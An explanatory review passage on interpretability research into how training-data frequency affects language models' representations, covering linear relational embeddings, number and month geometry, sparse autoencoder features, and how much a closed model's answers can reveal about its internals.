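If frequency shapes LREs, researchers may be able to use LREs to estimate how often a name appeared in training. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, a prediction method that averages many decision trees, to do this. One version received only measures of the model's output, namely the probability of the correct object and the accuracy over five attempts. The other also received the LRE's scores. They tested both versions on relations that were not in the forest's training data.

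With the LRE scores, about 70% of the predictions of an object's frequency in OLMo's corpus were within a factor of ten of the true count. Without them, the figure was about 30 points lower, only slightly better than guessing the average. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 8 with the LRE scores and about 67 without them. Of these scores, hard causality contributed the most to the predictions.

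They then fitted the forest on one model and applied it to the other, as if the second model's corpus were closed. The table gives the percentage of predictions within a factor of ten. The baseline always guesses the average frequency.

| Information used | Objects, fitted on OLMo, tested on GPT-J | Objects, fitted on GPT-J, tested on OLMo | Pairs, fitted on OLMo, tested on GPT-J | Pairs, fitted on GPT-J, tested on OLMo |
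|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRE scores | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| Answers and probabilities | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| Average frequency | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

The method worked well in only one direction. The LRE scores doubled the baseline's success for objects in GPT-J, but beat it by 8 points for objects in OLMo, which is less than the variation between runs. They made almost no difference for subject-object pairs in OLMo. Pair counts cluster around their average, so the baseline is already hard to beat.

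Answers and probabilities did worse. When tested on OLMo, they were no better than the baseline for objects and slightly worse for pairs. A ceiling effect may be part of the reason, since a model that already assigns a probability near 1 to the correct capital of France will answer the same way whether the training text mentioned it ten thousand times or ten million. The features were also crude, with only one probability and one accuracy figure per fact, so a more varied set of questions might do better.

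The accuracy of individual predictions varied so much that a single fact is far too unreliable a basis for an estimate. For GPT-J, the forest estimated that "Australia" occurred 3.0 million times, and the true count was 3.6 million. For the constellation Boötes, it estimated 974,550, but the true count was 2,817. Princess Diana's true count was 27,094, but the forest estimated 5,826 from measurements on Prince William as her son and 131 from those on Prince Harry.

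Using the method on an open-weight model would also require knowing the size of its training corpus, because Merullo and colleagues scaled the predictions by the ratio of the two models' training tokens. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from the method about models they did not test.

### A weaker link in a newer model

Rohweder and colleagues repeated part of this work on OLMo 3 7B with 28 relations. An LRE agreed with the model on 87.5% of capital cities but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They compared these faithfulness scores with counts from the model's published training text and with a new measure they call the *entity lens*.

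The lens estimates which words a model associates with a subject before the prompt asks a specific question. Like an LRE, it uses Jacobians, but it takes them from a neutral prompt, such as "Russia is known for", and from other subjects of the same type. For Russia, the associations might include "vodka" and "Kremlin". The lens score for a relation depends on how highly the model's answers to questions about that relation rank among these associations.

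| Measure | Rank correlation with LRE faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Frequency of the subject | 0.14 |
| Co-occurrence of subject and object | 0.46 |
| Frequency of the object | 0.57 |
| Entity lens | 0.74 |

The correlation with co-occurrence is much lower than the 0.82 that Merullo and colleagues reported, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness instead of causality, tested only the finished model, and used different relations. With only 28 relations, a correlation of 0.46 is also compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.7. Their result supports a link between frequency and linearity, but not the claim that co-occurrence predicts linearity better than object frequency does.

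They propose that a relation is linear to the extent that the subject readily evokes the answer. Training frequency could still be the underlying reason, because a subject that often appears next to an answer is more likely to evoke it. To find out, researchers would have to check whether counts still predict faithfulness among relations with the same lens score, which the study does not do.

Scoring errors can greatly change such correlations. Two of the 28 relations had years as answers, and both at first received perfect faithfulness scores. The tokenizer puts a separate space before each year, so the model and the LRE had matched only on the space. Leaving this error in place would have cut the lens's correlation from 0.74 to 0.42.

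The team also tested the frequency claim on individual countries, choosing 22 whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo 3 answered correctly. The LRE for capitals was right for 7 of the 9 countries in the standard dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 that the team had added, which appear less often in text. Its mistakes included Paris for both Ivory Coast and Morocco. A frequency effect would produce a difference in this direction, but with 22 countries it could be chance.

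The information may be present and linear even when the LRE is poor. An LRE is built from a handful of examples, whereas *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes linear probes trained on many examples of each relation. These probes recovered answers from subjects' hidden states in all five language models tested, and found a kind of linear structure that earlier work with Jacobians had missed. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) also reports linear structure that an adapted LRE method missed. The threshold of 1,000 co-occurrences might therefore mark the point at which LREs begin to work rather than the point at which the representation forms. Repeating the frequency comparison with trained probes would help distinguish these possibilities.

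### Two kinds of number structure

In experiments on numbers, researchers can go beyond correlations by altering the training text and training small models again. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Convergent Evolution* with models of about 300 million parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They studied the models' vectors for the numbers 0 to 999, each of which is a single token.

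In almost every language model they examined, these vectors have a periodic structure. Parts of the vector repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which appears as a spike at that period in a Fourier transform, the standard method for finding repeating patterns. Counts of how often each number occurs in the corpus have the same spikes, because people favour round numbers and so the counts rise and fall with a period of ten. The spikes on their own therefore don't show that the model has learned which numbers are even or what their last digits are.

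Fu and colleagues therefore distinguish a spike from usable information. To test for usable information, they trained a linear probe to identify a number's last digit from its vector. They proved that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for the probe to succeed. A simplified version of their argument places each two-digit number on a line at the sum of its digits. On average, numbers ending in 8 lie further along than numbers ending in 7, so the pattern repeats every ten numbers and produces a spike. But 28, 37 and 46 all sit at position 10, so their last digits can't be identified from their position.

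The team then changed the training text in ways that removed different kinds of information. The probe's score is

κ = (accuracy − 1/10) / (1 − 1/10)

which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe.

| Training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2% |
| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Only one number in each sequence | 45.0% |
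| Text cut into pieces of two tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers exchanged between unrelated texts | 28.8% |
| Every number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | about 0% |

The spikes were nearly identical in all seven cases. In the last one, the model could learn only how common each number was, and that was enough to produce the spikes. To learn usable information about last digits, the model needed context, both the words around a number and the other numbers nearby. Swapping the numbers between texts reduced the probe's accuracy from about 87% to 36%.

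This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed one thing at a time. It shows that the frequency of numerals is enough to create periodic structure, but not that it is the only cause. In a separate experiment, models trained only on randomly generated sums of up to nine digits developed the same periods, and probes could also read the last digit from their vectors. Carrying digits in long sums can evidently produce this structure too.

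The type of network matters too. An LSTM, an older design, had a larger spike at ten than the transformer, the design behind most current language models, but the LSTM's probe did no better than chance. Large open-weight models do have the usable structure. Probes identified remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in models of up to 671 billion parameters. A trace of number frequency inside a large model would therefore be unsurprising, and would be little evidence of how well the model calculates.

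### Why the months form a circle

Frequency can also affect how a network arranges its representations. In many language models, the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proved that certain word statistics produce such shapes in word embeddings. These are simple models that learn one vector per word from how often words appear near each other.

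The relevant statistic compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

log[P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))]

Here P(i) is the frequency of word i, and P(i, j) is the frequency with which i and j appear close together. The proof assumes a symmetry, namely that for two months this quantity depends only on how far apart they are in the year. March is then related to April as October is to November. Written out as a table of twelve rows and columns, each row is the one above it moved one place along. The main patterns in any such table are sine and cosine waves, and word embeddings learn the strongest patterns first. Month number m therefore receives the two leading coordinates

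a × cos(2πm/12) and a × sin(2πm/12)

which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Weaker waves with higher frequencies add ripples. For historical years, which do not repeat, a similar argument gives an open curve.

Dividing by P(i) × P(j) largely cancels out how common each month is, so the circle comes from the pattern of co-occurrences rather than from simple counts in the training data. In the claim about LREs, by contrast, the number of co-occurrences does matter.

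Karkada and colleagues next removed every direct co-occurrence between two months from the statistics of English Wikipedia. The embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the correct order, because many other words are seasonal. (The researchers left out May, which is also a common verb.) For example, "ski" appears more often near December than near August, and "beach" appears more often near August. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but number words such as "one" and "two" were not. The team proved that with enough seasonal words, deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly affects the strongest patterns.

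A count of direct co-occurrences can therefore understate how much a model can learn about a relation from a corpus. Indirect evidence of this kind works for the order of the months because the whole vocabulary reflects the seasons. It should help much less with a fact such as the name of somebody's mother, because the surrounding vocabulary contains few clues to it. That may be one reason direct counts predict LREs as well as they do.

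The proof covers only word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues found that its predictions closely matched the hidden states of large language models, but those models can also use context. When a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the circle became more regular in later layers. The team removed the co-occurrences from the statistics used to build a word embedding, not from a language model's training text, so the experiment does not directly show that the circle would survive in a language model.

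### Popular subjects leave a stronger trace

A model's hidden state for a subject may also show how familiar the subject is to the model. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave 12,293 factual questions to each of two open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject. To measure this, they blocked information from passing from the subject's name to the rest of the prompt and checked how much the model's predictions changed. If a model wrongly says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, for example, the answer probably comes from the many texts that connect Obama with that city. If the person is unfamiliar, the wrong city the model gives may have little to do with the name.

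The table shows how Llama 3 8B's answers were distributed for the least and most popular subjects, by Wikipedia page views.

| Subjects | Correct | Wrong, strongly dependent on the subject | Wrong, weakly dependent on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Popularity therefore correlated with both more correct answers and more errors caused by a familiar association. Hu and colleagues suspected this kind of error in the answers to their questions about scientists.

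The hidden states also differed. In the middle layers, the subject's vector was about 5% shorter for wrong answers that depended weakly on the subject than for correct answers, but about the same length for wrong answers that depended strongly on the subject. Cheang and colleagues conclude that these states reflect whether a model is drawing on what it has learned about the subject, not whether its answer is true. They did not plot length against page views, so the link between length and popularity is indirect, based on comparing the three groups of answers. The direction of the link also depends on which vector is measured, since the stored token vectors that Deng and colleagues used are shorter for common tokens, not longer.

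Post-training can hide this sort of signal from anyone who sees only the output. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 22,267 questions to compare five open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after post-training. Before post-training, the models rarely gave a wrong answer with a probability of 95% or more. Afterwards, they did so 10 to 35 times as often, and most often for moderately to very obscure subjects. Part of the increase came from the chat format, but confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common in three post-trained models given the same plain prompts as before.

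The excess confidence appeared only in roughly the last 15% of the layers. Before that, the models did not clearly favour the wrong answer over the alternatives. A high output probability from a finished chat model is therefore poor evidence that the subject was common in its training data, even if an earlier layer still reflects the uncertainty. Similarly, in the counting experiments, open-weight models had a correct count internally but gave a wrong answer.

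Post-training also changes hidden states more broadly. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured how many independent directions the hidden states of OLMo and Pythia models used. The number fell, rose and fell again during pre-training, which they attribute partly to the very uneven frequencies of tokens. In a post-trained version of Llama, fine-tuning on demonstrations increased the number, and reinforcement learning then reduced it. Merullo and colleagues measured their thresholds in models without these later stages, so the thresholds may differ after post-training.

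### Which concepts have a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's own researchers have looked for frequency inside a commercial model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, studied Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model at the time, in the post-trained form that customers used. They trained *sparse autoencoders*, separate small networks that describe a model's hidden state as a sum of a few recognisable parts:

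x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the hidden state, b is a constant, and each d is a direction, called a *feature*, that should correspond to one concept. The number f measures how active that feature is. Training rewards an accurate sum but penalises activity, so fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and another to errors in computer code.

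The team trained three autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, of which roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million ever became active. To find out which concepts had their own feature, the researchers gave Claude the names of chemical elements, cities, animals or foods, 100 to 200 at a time. They took the five most active features for each name, had Claude describe what those features responded to, and asked a person to judge whether any description matched the concept.

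Common concepts nearly always had a feature, and rare ones usually did not. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the chance of finding one followed an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of the concept's frequency. The curve passed 50% at a frequency just below

1 / (number of live features)

For the largest autoencoder, that is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, an autoencoder would need about a billion live features to have a separate feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens.

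This frequency threshold may be a property of the autoencoders rather than of Claude. The researchers trained the autoencoders on text very similar to Claude's pre-training data, so a concept that was rare for Claude was also rare for the autoencoders. They acknowledge that they cannot tell which frequency matters. The threshold fell about twelvefold between the smallest autoencoder and the largest while Claude stayed the same, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the autoencoder.

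Claude could also list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. A model can represent a borough by combining broader features, so the lack of a dedicated feature doesn't mean the information is absent.

Someone with access to the model could separate the two explanations by training an autoencoder on text in which common and rare concepts appear equally often. If concepts that were common in Claude's pre-training data still acquired features more readily, the cause would probably be Claude's representations. If the difference disappeared, the original curve would mainly be a result of the autoencoder's training.

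## How far answers can confirm claims about representations

Outsiders can test a claim about the representations of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra only by drawing inferences from its answers. The claim gains support if the answers show a pattern that would be expected if it were true. How much support it gains depends on how likely the same pattern would be if the claim were false.

### What a successful prediction is worth

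Bayes' rule gives the probability of the claim once the pattern has appeared:

P(claim | pattern) = P(pattern | claim) × P(claim) / [P(pattern | claim) × P(claim) + P(pattern | rivals) × P(rivals)]

Suppose a researcher starts with a probability of 0.5 for the claim, then observes the predicted pattern, which is 90% likely if the claim is true. If the pattern is 70% likely under the rival explanations, the claim's probability rises only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35) = 0.56. If the same pattern is 20% likely under the rivals, the probability rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82.

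Repeating the test helps less if the same rival explanation fits every result. Ten independent successes of the weaker kind would raise the probability of the claim from 0.5 to about 0.93. But if models are less practised at every rare task, results from acronyms, sorting and ciphers are not independent, and the tenth matched pair adds little to the first nine.

It is harder to confirm a claim about representations than to confirm that answers depend on training frequency. A good design can exclude other explanations for that dependence, such as intrinsic difficulty. But the alternatives to a claim about representations include every other way frequency could affect a network, and these also predict that common items will be easier.

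In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) use a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr that separates the problem a system solves (the computational level), its representations and procedures (the algorithmic level), and the physical parts that carry them out (the implementation level). They place the experiments by McCoy and colleagues at the computational level. McCoy and colleagues do the same in a footnote, saying they do not claim that language models compute the two factors in Bayes' rule. A model only has to behave like a system that does. Their results therefore support a prediction about behaviour but do not show what mechanism produces it.

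### Which internal claims the results bear on

For ciphers, the claim to confirm is that a model has a separate route for rot-13, such as stored coded forms of words, alongside a general method of counting through the alphabet. The main alternative is a single counting method that works more reliably for well-practised shifts. Both predict the peak at rot-13, so it does little to distinguish them. GPT-4 can recover nonsense words from wrongly decoded letters, mostly under rot-13. This is better evidence for a separate route, because a single counting method doesn't obviously explain why the final answer would be better than the working, though it doesn't show what form the stored material takes. The cipher results also don't test the claim that frequency produces linear relational embeddings (LREs), because LREs concern factual relations.

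Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. GPT-4 might have had only a rough count and guessed a common number, or it might have had the exact count and replaced it while producing the answer. Researchers have found apparent examples of both in open-weight models, and GPT-4's accuracy at 29 and 30 is consistent with either. The spread of its errors would be more informative. A rough count should produce a wider spread as lists get longer, while a late replacement could change 29 to 30 every time without affecting other numbers.

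Only the results on facts relate directly to LREs, and the connection is loose. In OLMo-7B, Merullo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between a relation's causality score and the model's accuracy after five examples, so accuracy accounts for roughly 55% of the variation in causality, even in a model whose internals researchers can inspect. Accuracy was far above causality for constellations and for the companies that make certain products, but at one point the relation between foods and their countries of origin had a causality score of 65% and an accuracy of only 42%.

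A frontier model that recalls popular facts better than rare ones might have linear maps for the popular ones. It might equally have stored fewer of the rare facts, or stored them in a form that is harder to recall. These alternative explanations predict the gap about as strongly as the linear claim does, so observing the gap raises the probability of the linear claim about as much as in the weaker example above, from 0.5 to 0.56.

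### Reasons to expect similar representations

One reason to extend findings from small models to frontier models is that all of them begin with next-word prediction on broadly similar text. Ku and colleagues point out that researchers understand the training objective well even when they don't understand the resulting network. If the objective strongly favours one solution, models from different companies should arrive at it independently.

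Studies of how open models represent numbers give some evidence about what closed models represent. Fu and colleagues found the same periodic structure in the number vectors of transformers, newer designs such as Mamba and Kimi-Linear, and much older word embeddings. They compare this to the independent evolution of eyes in unrelated animals. Probes could also read last digits in models of very different sizes, so it would be surprising if a closed model trained on similar text lacked this information.

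Graded effects also support the argument. If each exposure strengthens an association, accuracy should follow the order of task frequencies, not just differ between common and rare tasks. If five variants of a task are equally difficult, a model's accuracy will match the order of their frequencies by chance only once in 120 times. Such a match would be strong evidence against explanations that don't involve frequency, but it would not favour linear maps over other mechanisms that improve with exposure.

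But a shared objective doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism. In Ku and colleagues' own analogy, all birds obey the same aerodynamics, but some flap and others soar. Fu and colleagues found similar variation in networks trained on the same text. Changing only the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, lowered a transformer's score for last-digit information from 85% to 72%. In another experiment, they trained networks to add numbers that each fit in a single token, and the resulting structure depended on the optimizer and the random starting point. When the numbers took up several tokens, both optimizers led to the same structure. So convergence is a good assumption when a task has few possible solutions, but it is not known whether recalling obscure facts is such a task.

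### Identical answers from different representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved in *Not all solutions are created equal* that two networks can give identical answers to everything and still have different representations. They studied a simple network with two layers. The first turns an input x into a hidden state h, and the second turns the hidden state into an output y:

h = W₁x and y = W₂h

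Now choose any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁ and replace W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output stays the same because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel:

y = W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x

But the hidden state is now Qh. Suppose the hidden states for "cat" and "dog" were (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. The matrix Q with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) leaves "cat" at (1, 0) and moves "dog" to (1, 1), only 45 degrees away. A researcher examining the hidden states would say that only the second network represents cats and dogs as similar, but no question put to the networks could reveal this difference.

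A network's hidden states can vary so much without changing its answers that Braun and colleagues found a solution whose hidden states formed the shape of an elephant when plotted. The network still correctly sorted items into an unrelated hierarchy.

Training can limit this freedom. Braun and colleagues also proved that among the solutions with the smallest weights, the training data alone determine how similar any two hidden states are. Networks that keep working when their parameters change slightly must also have representations that reflect the task, but coping with noisy inputs or doing well on new examples doesn't require this. Learning how a company trained its model, for instance whether it penalised large weights, might therefore reveal more about the representations than many more correct answers would. The proofs cover two-layer linear networks, and simulations gave similar results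 in nonlinear ones, but neither establishes how tightly training constrains a large transformer.

Some kinds of answers constrain representations more than others. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) compares networks by what can be predicted from their hidden states. Networks with similar representations support the same predictions, but the reverse need not hold. Similarity in predictions becomes a closer match to similarity in representations as tasks demand finer distinctions, and the two coincide when the task is to reconstruct the entire input. This favours tests with many detailed answers over tests with a single score.

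Mechanisms may also vary within one model. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that networks often have several mechanisms for what should be one function, and that these interfere with each other. If that is true of factual recall, a model might find the capital of France in one way and the capital of Burkina Faso in another. Researchers could then infer little about how it handles obscure countries from how it handles famous ones, and the obscure ones are the cases that matter for frequency. This is still a hypothesis, but tests on small models often average results over a whole relation, such as country to capital, and could miss such differences.

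### One model, several frequency effects

Even the size of a frequency effect depends on how researchers read a model's answers. White and Arase (2026) showed this with *FreqBLiMP*, a test of whether language models can still recognise grammatical sentences when the words are rare. Each item pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, such as "Splicers weren't readjusted" and "Splicers weren't flounced". The second is ungrammatical because "flounce" does not normally take an object.

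The test covers 67 grammatical patterns, with 1,000 pairs for each pattern at each of three levels of word frequency. White and Arase took the word frequencies from a public word list, so these are a proxy for the frequencies in a model's training data. The typical word at the most common level is about 160 times as frequent as the typical word at the rarest.

They scored the same models in three ways. First, they compared the probabilities of the two sentences. Second, they repeated the comparison after adding a line stating that the following sentence is grammatically acceptable. Third, they asked the models whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes". The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed between the most common words and the rarest.

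| Model | Sentence probability | With the added line | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −1.6 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.8 | −0.1 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.4 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B after instruction tuning | +1.7 | −0.6 | −4.5 |

Gemma is more sensitive to frequency than Llama when measured by sentence probability, but Llama is almost three times as sensitive as Gemma when measured by yes-or-no answers. For the instruction-tuned Llama, the direction of the effect also changes between measures. Each model's parameters and training data are the same in every column, so the differences come from how sensitivity is measured.

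Some individual patterns show much larger effects than the averages. One pattern tests whether a verb can be used without an object, as in "She is eating" but not "She is devouring". Rare words lowered accuracy on this pattern by 1.6 points when White and Arase compared sentence probabilities and by 14.4 points when they used yes-or-no answers. The smaller drop may partly reflect the fact that accuracy by sentence probability started at only 67%, which left less room to fall toward the 50% expected from guessing.

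Some of the decline may come from the test sentences rather than the models. Three native English speakers also did worse on the rare sentences in the patterns where the models had declined. When they made a choice, their accuracy fell from 97.7% to 87.7%, and they declined to choose about a third of the time. When White and Arase kept only the items that at least two of the three people had answered as intended, the models' decline on these patterns shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points.

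The study also shows that word frequency can strongly affect a model's probabilities without changing its choices much. In every model without instruction tuning, grammatical sentences became steadily less probable as their words became rarer. But the ungrammatical sentences became less probable too, so the models usually still gave the grammatical one a higher probability, and someone who saw only their choices would conclude that frequency hardly mattered.

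With a closed model, an outsider usually gets even less information than the third column lists. White and Arase could compare the probabilities of "Yes" for two sentences, but an outsider may see only that a chat model answers "Yes" to both. A frequency effect measured this way cannot support a claim about hidden states, because the same hidden states could produce a different effect under another scoring method. White and Arase recommend studying the representations directly as a next step.

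Adding a memory to a model can also change the effect. In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, Liu and Kim (2026) tested GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters, on similar pairs of sentences. For sentences with relative clauses, it scored 89% when the words were common and 41% when they were rare. They then gave it a store of passages indexed by hidden state. For each new word, the system found similar passages and mixed the words that had followed them into the model's predictions:

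P(word) = 0.25 × P(word from stored passages) + 0.75 × P(word from the model)

Accuracy rose to 95% on common words and 70% on rare ones, which cut the gap from 48 points to 25. The model's parameters had not changed. A company could similarly narrow the gap by giving its chatbot a search tool, and an outsider might wrongly infer that the model itself now represented rare words better.

Liu and Kim also found that retrieval helped rare words mainly when the stored passages had the same grammatical structure. Searching by word meaning alone mostly did not help. This suggests that GPT-2's hidden states still contained useful information about the structure of sentences it got wrong.

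### Asking which numbers are alike

Psychologists have long tried to recover people's mental representations by asking which things seem similar. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* They asked six models, including the closed models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. This took a million questions per model and cost about $160 for Claude.

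They compared the ratings with two simple measures. One treats numbers as quantities and works out to

similarity in size = smaller number / larger number

so that 100 and 200 have a similarity of 0.5. The other treats numbers as strings of digits and counts the changes needed to turn one into the other. Going from 100 to 200 takes just one. Together, the two measures explained 73% of the variation in the ratings on average, while size alone explained 61% and digits alone 21%. The models apparently treated a number partly as a quantity and partly as a piece of text.

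The ratings followed the numbers' size more closely when the prompt marked them as integers, and their digits more closely when it marked them as strings. The ratings therefore reflect how a model interprets the question as well as how it represents the numbers.

Marjieh and colleagues also tested whether similar digits led the models to wrong decisions. They asked the models to choose between test tubes containing 685 and 791 parts per million of a chemical when the target was 785. The right choice is 791, although 685 shares more digits with 785. The table compares these decisions with the similarity ratings for two of the models.

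| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in ratings explained by size alone | 43% | 78% |
| Variation in ratings explained by digits alone | 36% | 11% |
| Wrong test tube, three-digit numbers | 0.02% | 11.4% |
| Wrong test tube, five-digit numbers | 0.41% | 19.0% |

The ratings suggest that digits influence GPT-4o much more than Llama, but Llama made far more of the mistakes that this influence should cause. The similarity question may have been more ambiguous for GPT-4o than the test-tube question. Whatever the reason, a map based on a model's similarity ratings failed to predict its answers to another kind of question, so it is risky to treat such a map as a map of the model's representation.

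Marjieh and colleagues compared the ratings with internal activity only for Llama 3.1 8B. Linear probes recovered both measures, and the size probe correlated at 0.92 with similarity in size. But the probes were applied to the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the model gave its rating, so finding both measures there is less surprising than finding them in the representation of a single number would be. The study also did not alter the hidden states to see whether the ratings changed, and it included no reasoning models.

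Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested the method more thoroughly in *From Associations to Activations*, using eight open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 5,000 common English nouns. In one task, the model was given a noun and picked the two most closely related nouns from a list of 16. It did this 313 times for each noun, so that every noun was compared with all the others. In the other task, the model listed five words associated with a noun, 126 times per noun. The researchers used the answers to calculate how similar each pair of nouns was, then compared these results with the similarity of the models' hidden states for the same pairs.

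| Source of the similarities | Average correlation with the model's hidden states |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's choices among 16 nouns | 0.43 |
| FastText, an older set of word vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |

So answers carry information about representations, but a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only 18% of the variation. The other models' hidden states predicted the model's representations far better than more than a million of its own answers did. When Schiekiera and colleagues predicted similarities for held-out words, the other models and two older language tools together explained 56.9% of the variation. Adding the model's answers raised this to 58.7%.

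This is good evidence that language models have similar internal representations. The best guess about a closed model's representations may therefore come from examining open models, adjusted slightly for the closed model's own answers. But the eight models were similar in size and design, so we can't conclude that a model a hundred times larger would have similar representations.

The method also works less well for rarer words. The correlation between choices and hidden states was 0.37 for the least frequent third of the nouns, 0.44 for the middle third and 0.47 for the most frequent third. All 5,000 nouns were fairly common, so the correlation might be even lower for rare words. A researcher who used similarity judgments to compare common and rare words in a closed model could therefore find a difference that came from the method. To correct for this, the researcher would need to know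 how well the method works at each level of frequency, which can be measured only in models with open weights.

### Tests that could tell the explanations apart

Confirming a precise prediction made in advance would support a claim more strongly than finding another gap between common and rare items. Suppose a sudden change in a model's answers at around 2,000 co-occurrences has a probability of 0.6 if the claim is true and only 0.1 if its rivals are. If the change appears, the claim's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.86, more than in either of the earlier examples, although the prediction was less likely to succeed.

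The thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found are not yet good enough for this, because nobody knows how they change with model size. Extending a line on logarithmic scales to a trillion parameters gives a threshold of about 30 co-occurrences if the line is drawn through OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, but about 280 if it is drawn through OLMo-1B and GPT-J. Researchers could improve the estimate using the K2-Horizon family, which has models in a range of sizes. They could measure the threshold in the smaller models and publish a prediction for the largest before testing it.

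They would also need to find a feature of the answers that changes at the threshold. Accuracy is unsuitable, as the constellations show. Even then, if the frequency proxy is often wrong by a factor of ten, a sharp change at 2,000 would look like a gradual one between 200 and 20,000.

Researchers could replace the invented likelihoods with measured ones by studying answers and hidden states in the same large model. For example, they could take 40 relations, half with strong LREs and half without, and look for a pattern of answers that distinguishes the two groups. If the pattern appeared for 16 of the 20 relations with strong LREs and 4 of the 20 others, the likelihoods would be 0.8 and 0.2. Finding the pattern for a relation in a closed model would then raise the probability that the relation has a strong LRE from a prior of 0.5 to 0.8, provided that the closed model resembled the one used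 for calibration. Researchers could test that assumption by first checking the pattern in a large model from another company. The two groups should also be similar in frequency and in how accurately the model answers, or the pattern might reflect only differences in frequency or accuracy.

Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a useful open-weight model for such work. Researchers would still have to estimate the training frequencies, but they could make an exact comparison between the model's answers and its hidden states.

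Researchers who have a model's weights can also check whether it uses the information that probes find in it. One method that Ku and colleagues describe is *activation patching*, which copies internal activity from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model can name an obscure band's bassist only after reading part of the band's Wikipedia article. Researchers could copy the hidden state for the band's name from the run with the passage into the run without it. If the model then answered correctly, the weak point would probably be its representation of the band's name. The passage would have to leave out the bassist's name, since the copied state might otherwise carry the answer into the second run.

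Developers could settle much more because they have both the weights and the training text. They could count how often pairs of names occur together, including in synthetic and post-training data, and publish average LRE scores for each frequency range without releasing the text. Outside researchers could fix the list of relations beforehand to prevent developers from choosing favourable examples.

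An experiment with invented facts would be even better. A developer could write several thousand facts about people who don't exist and randomly assign each to appear 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times in the training text. Random assignment would remove the usual link between a fact's frequency and its difficulty. Outsiders would receive the questions but not the counts, and use the model's answers to predict which facts were common and which had linear representations. The developer could then compare these predictions with the true counts and the hidden states.
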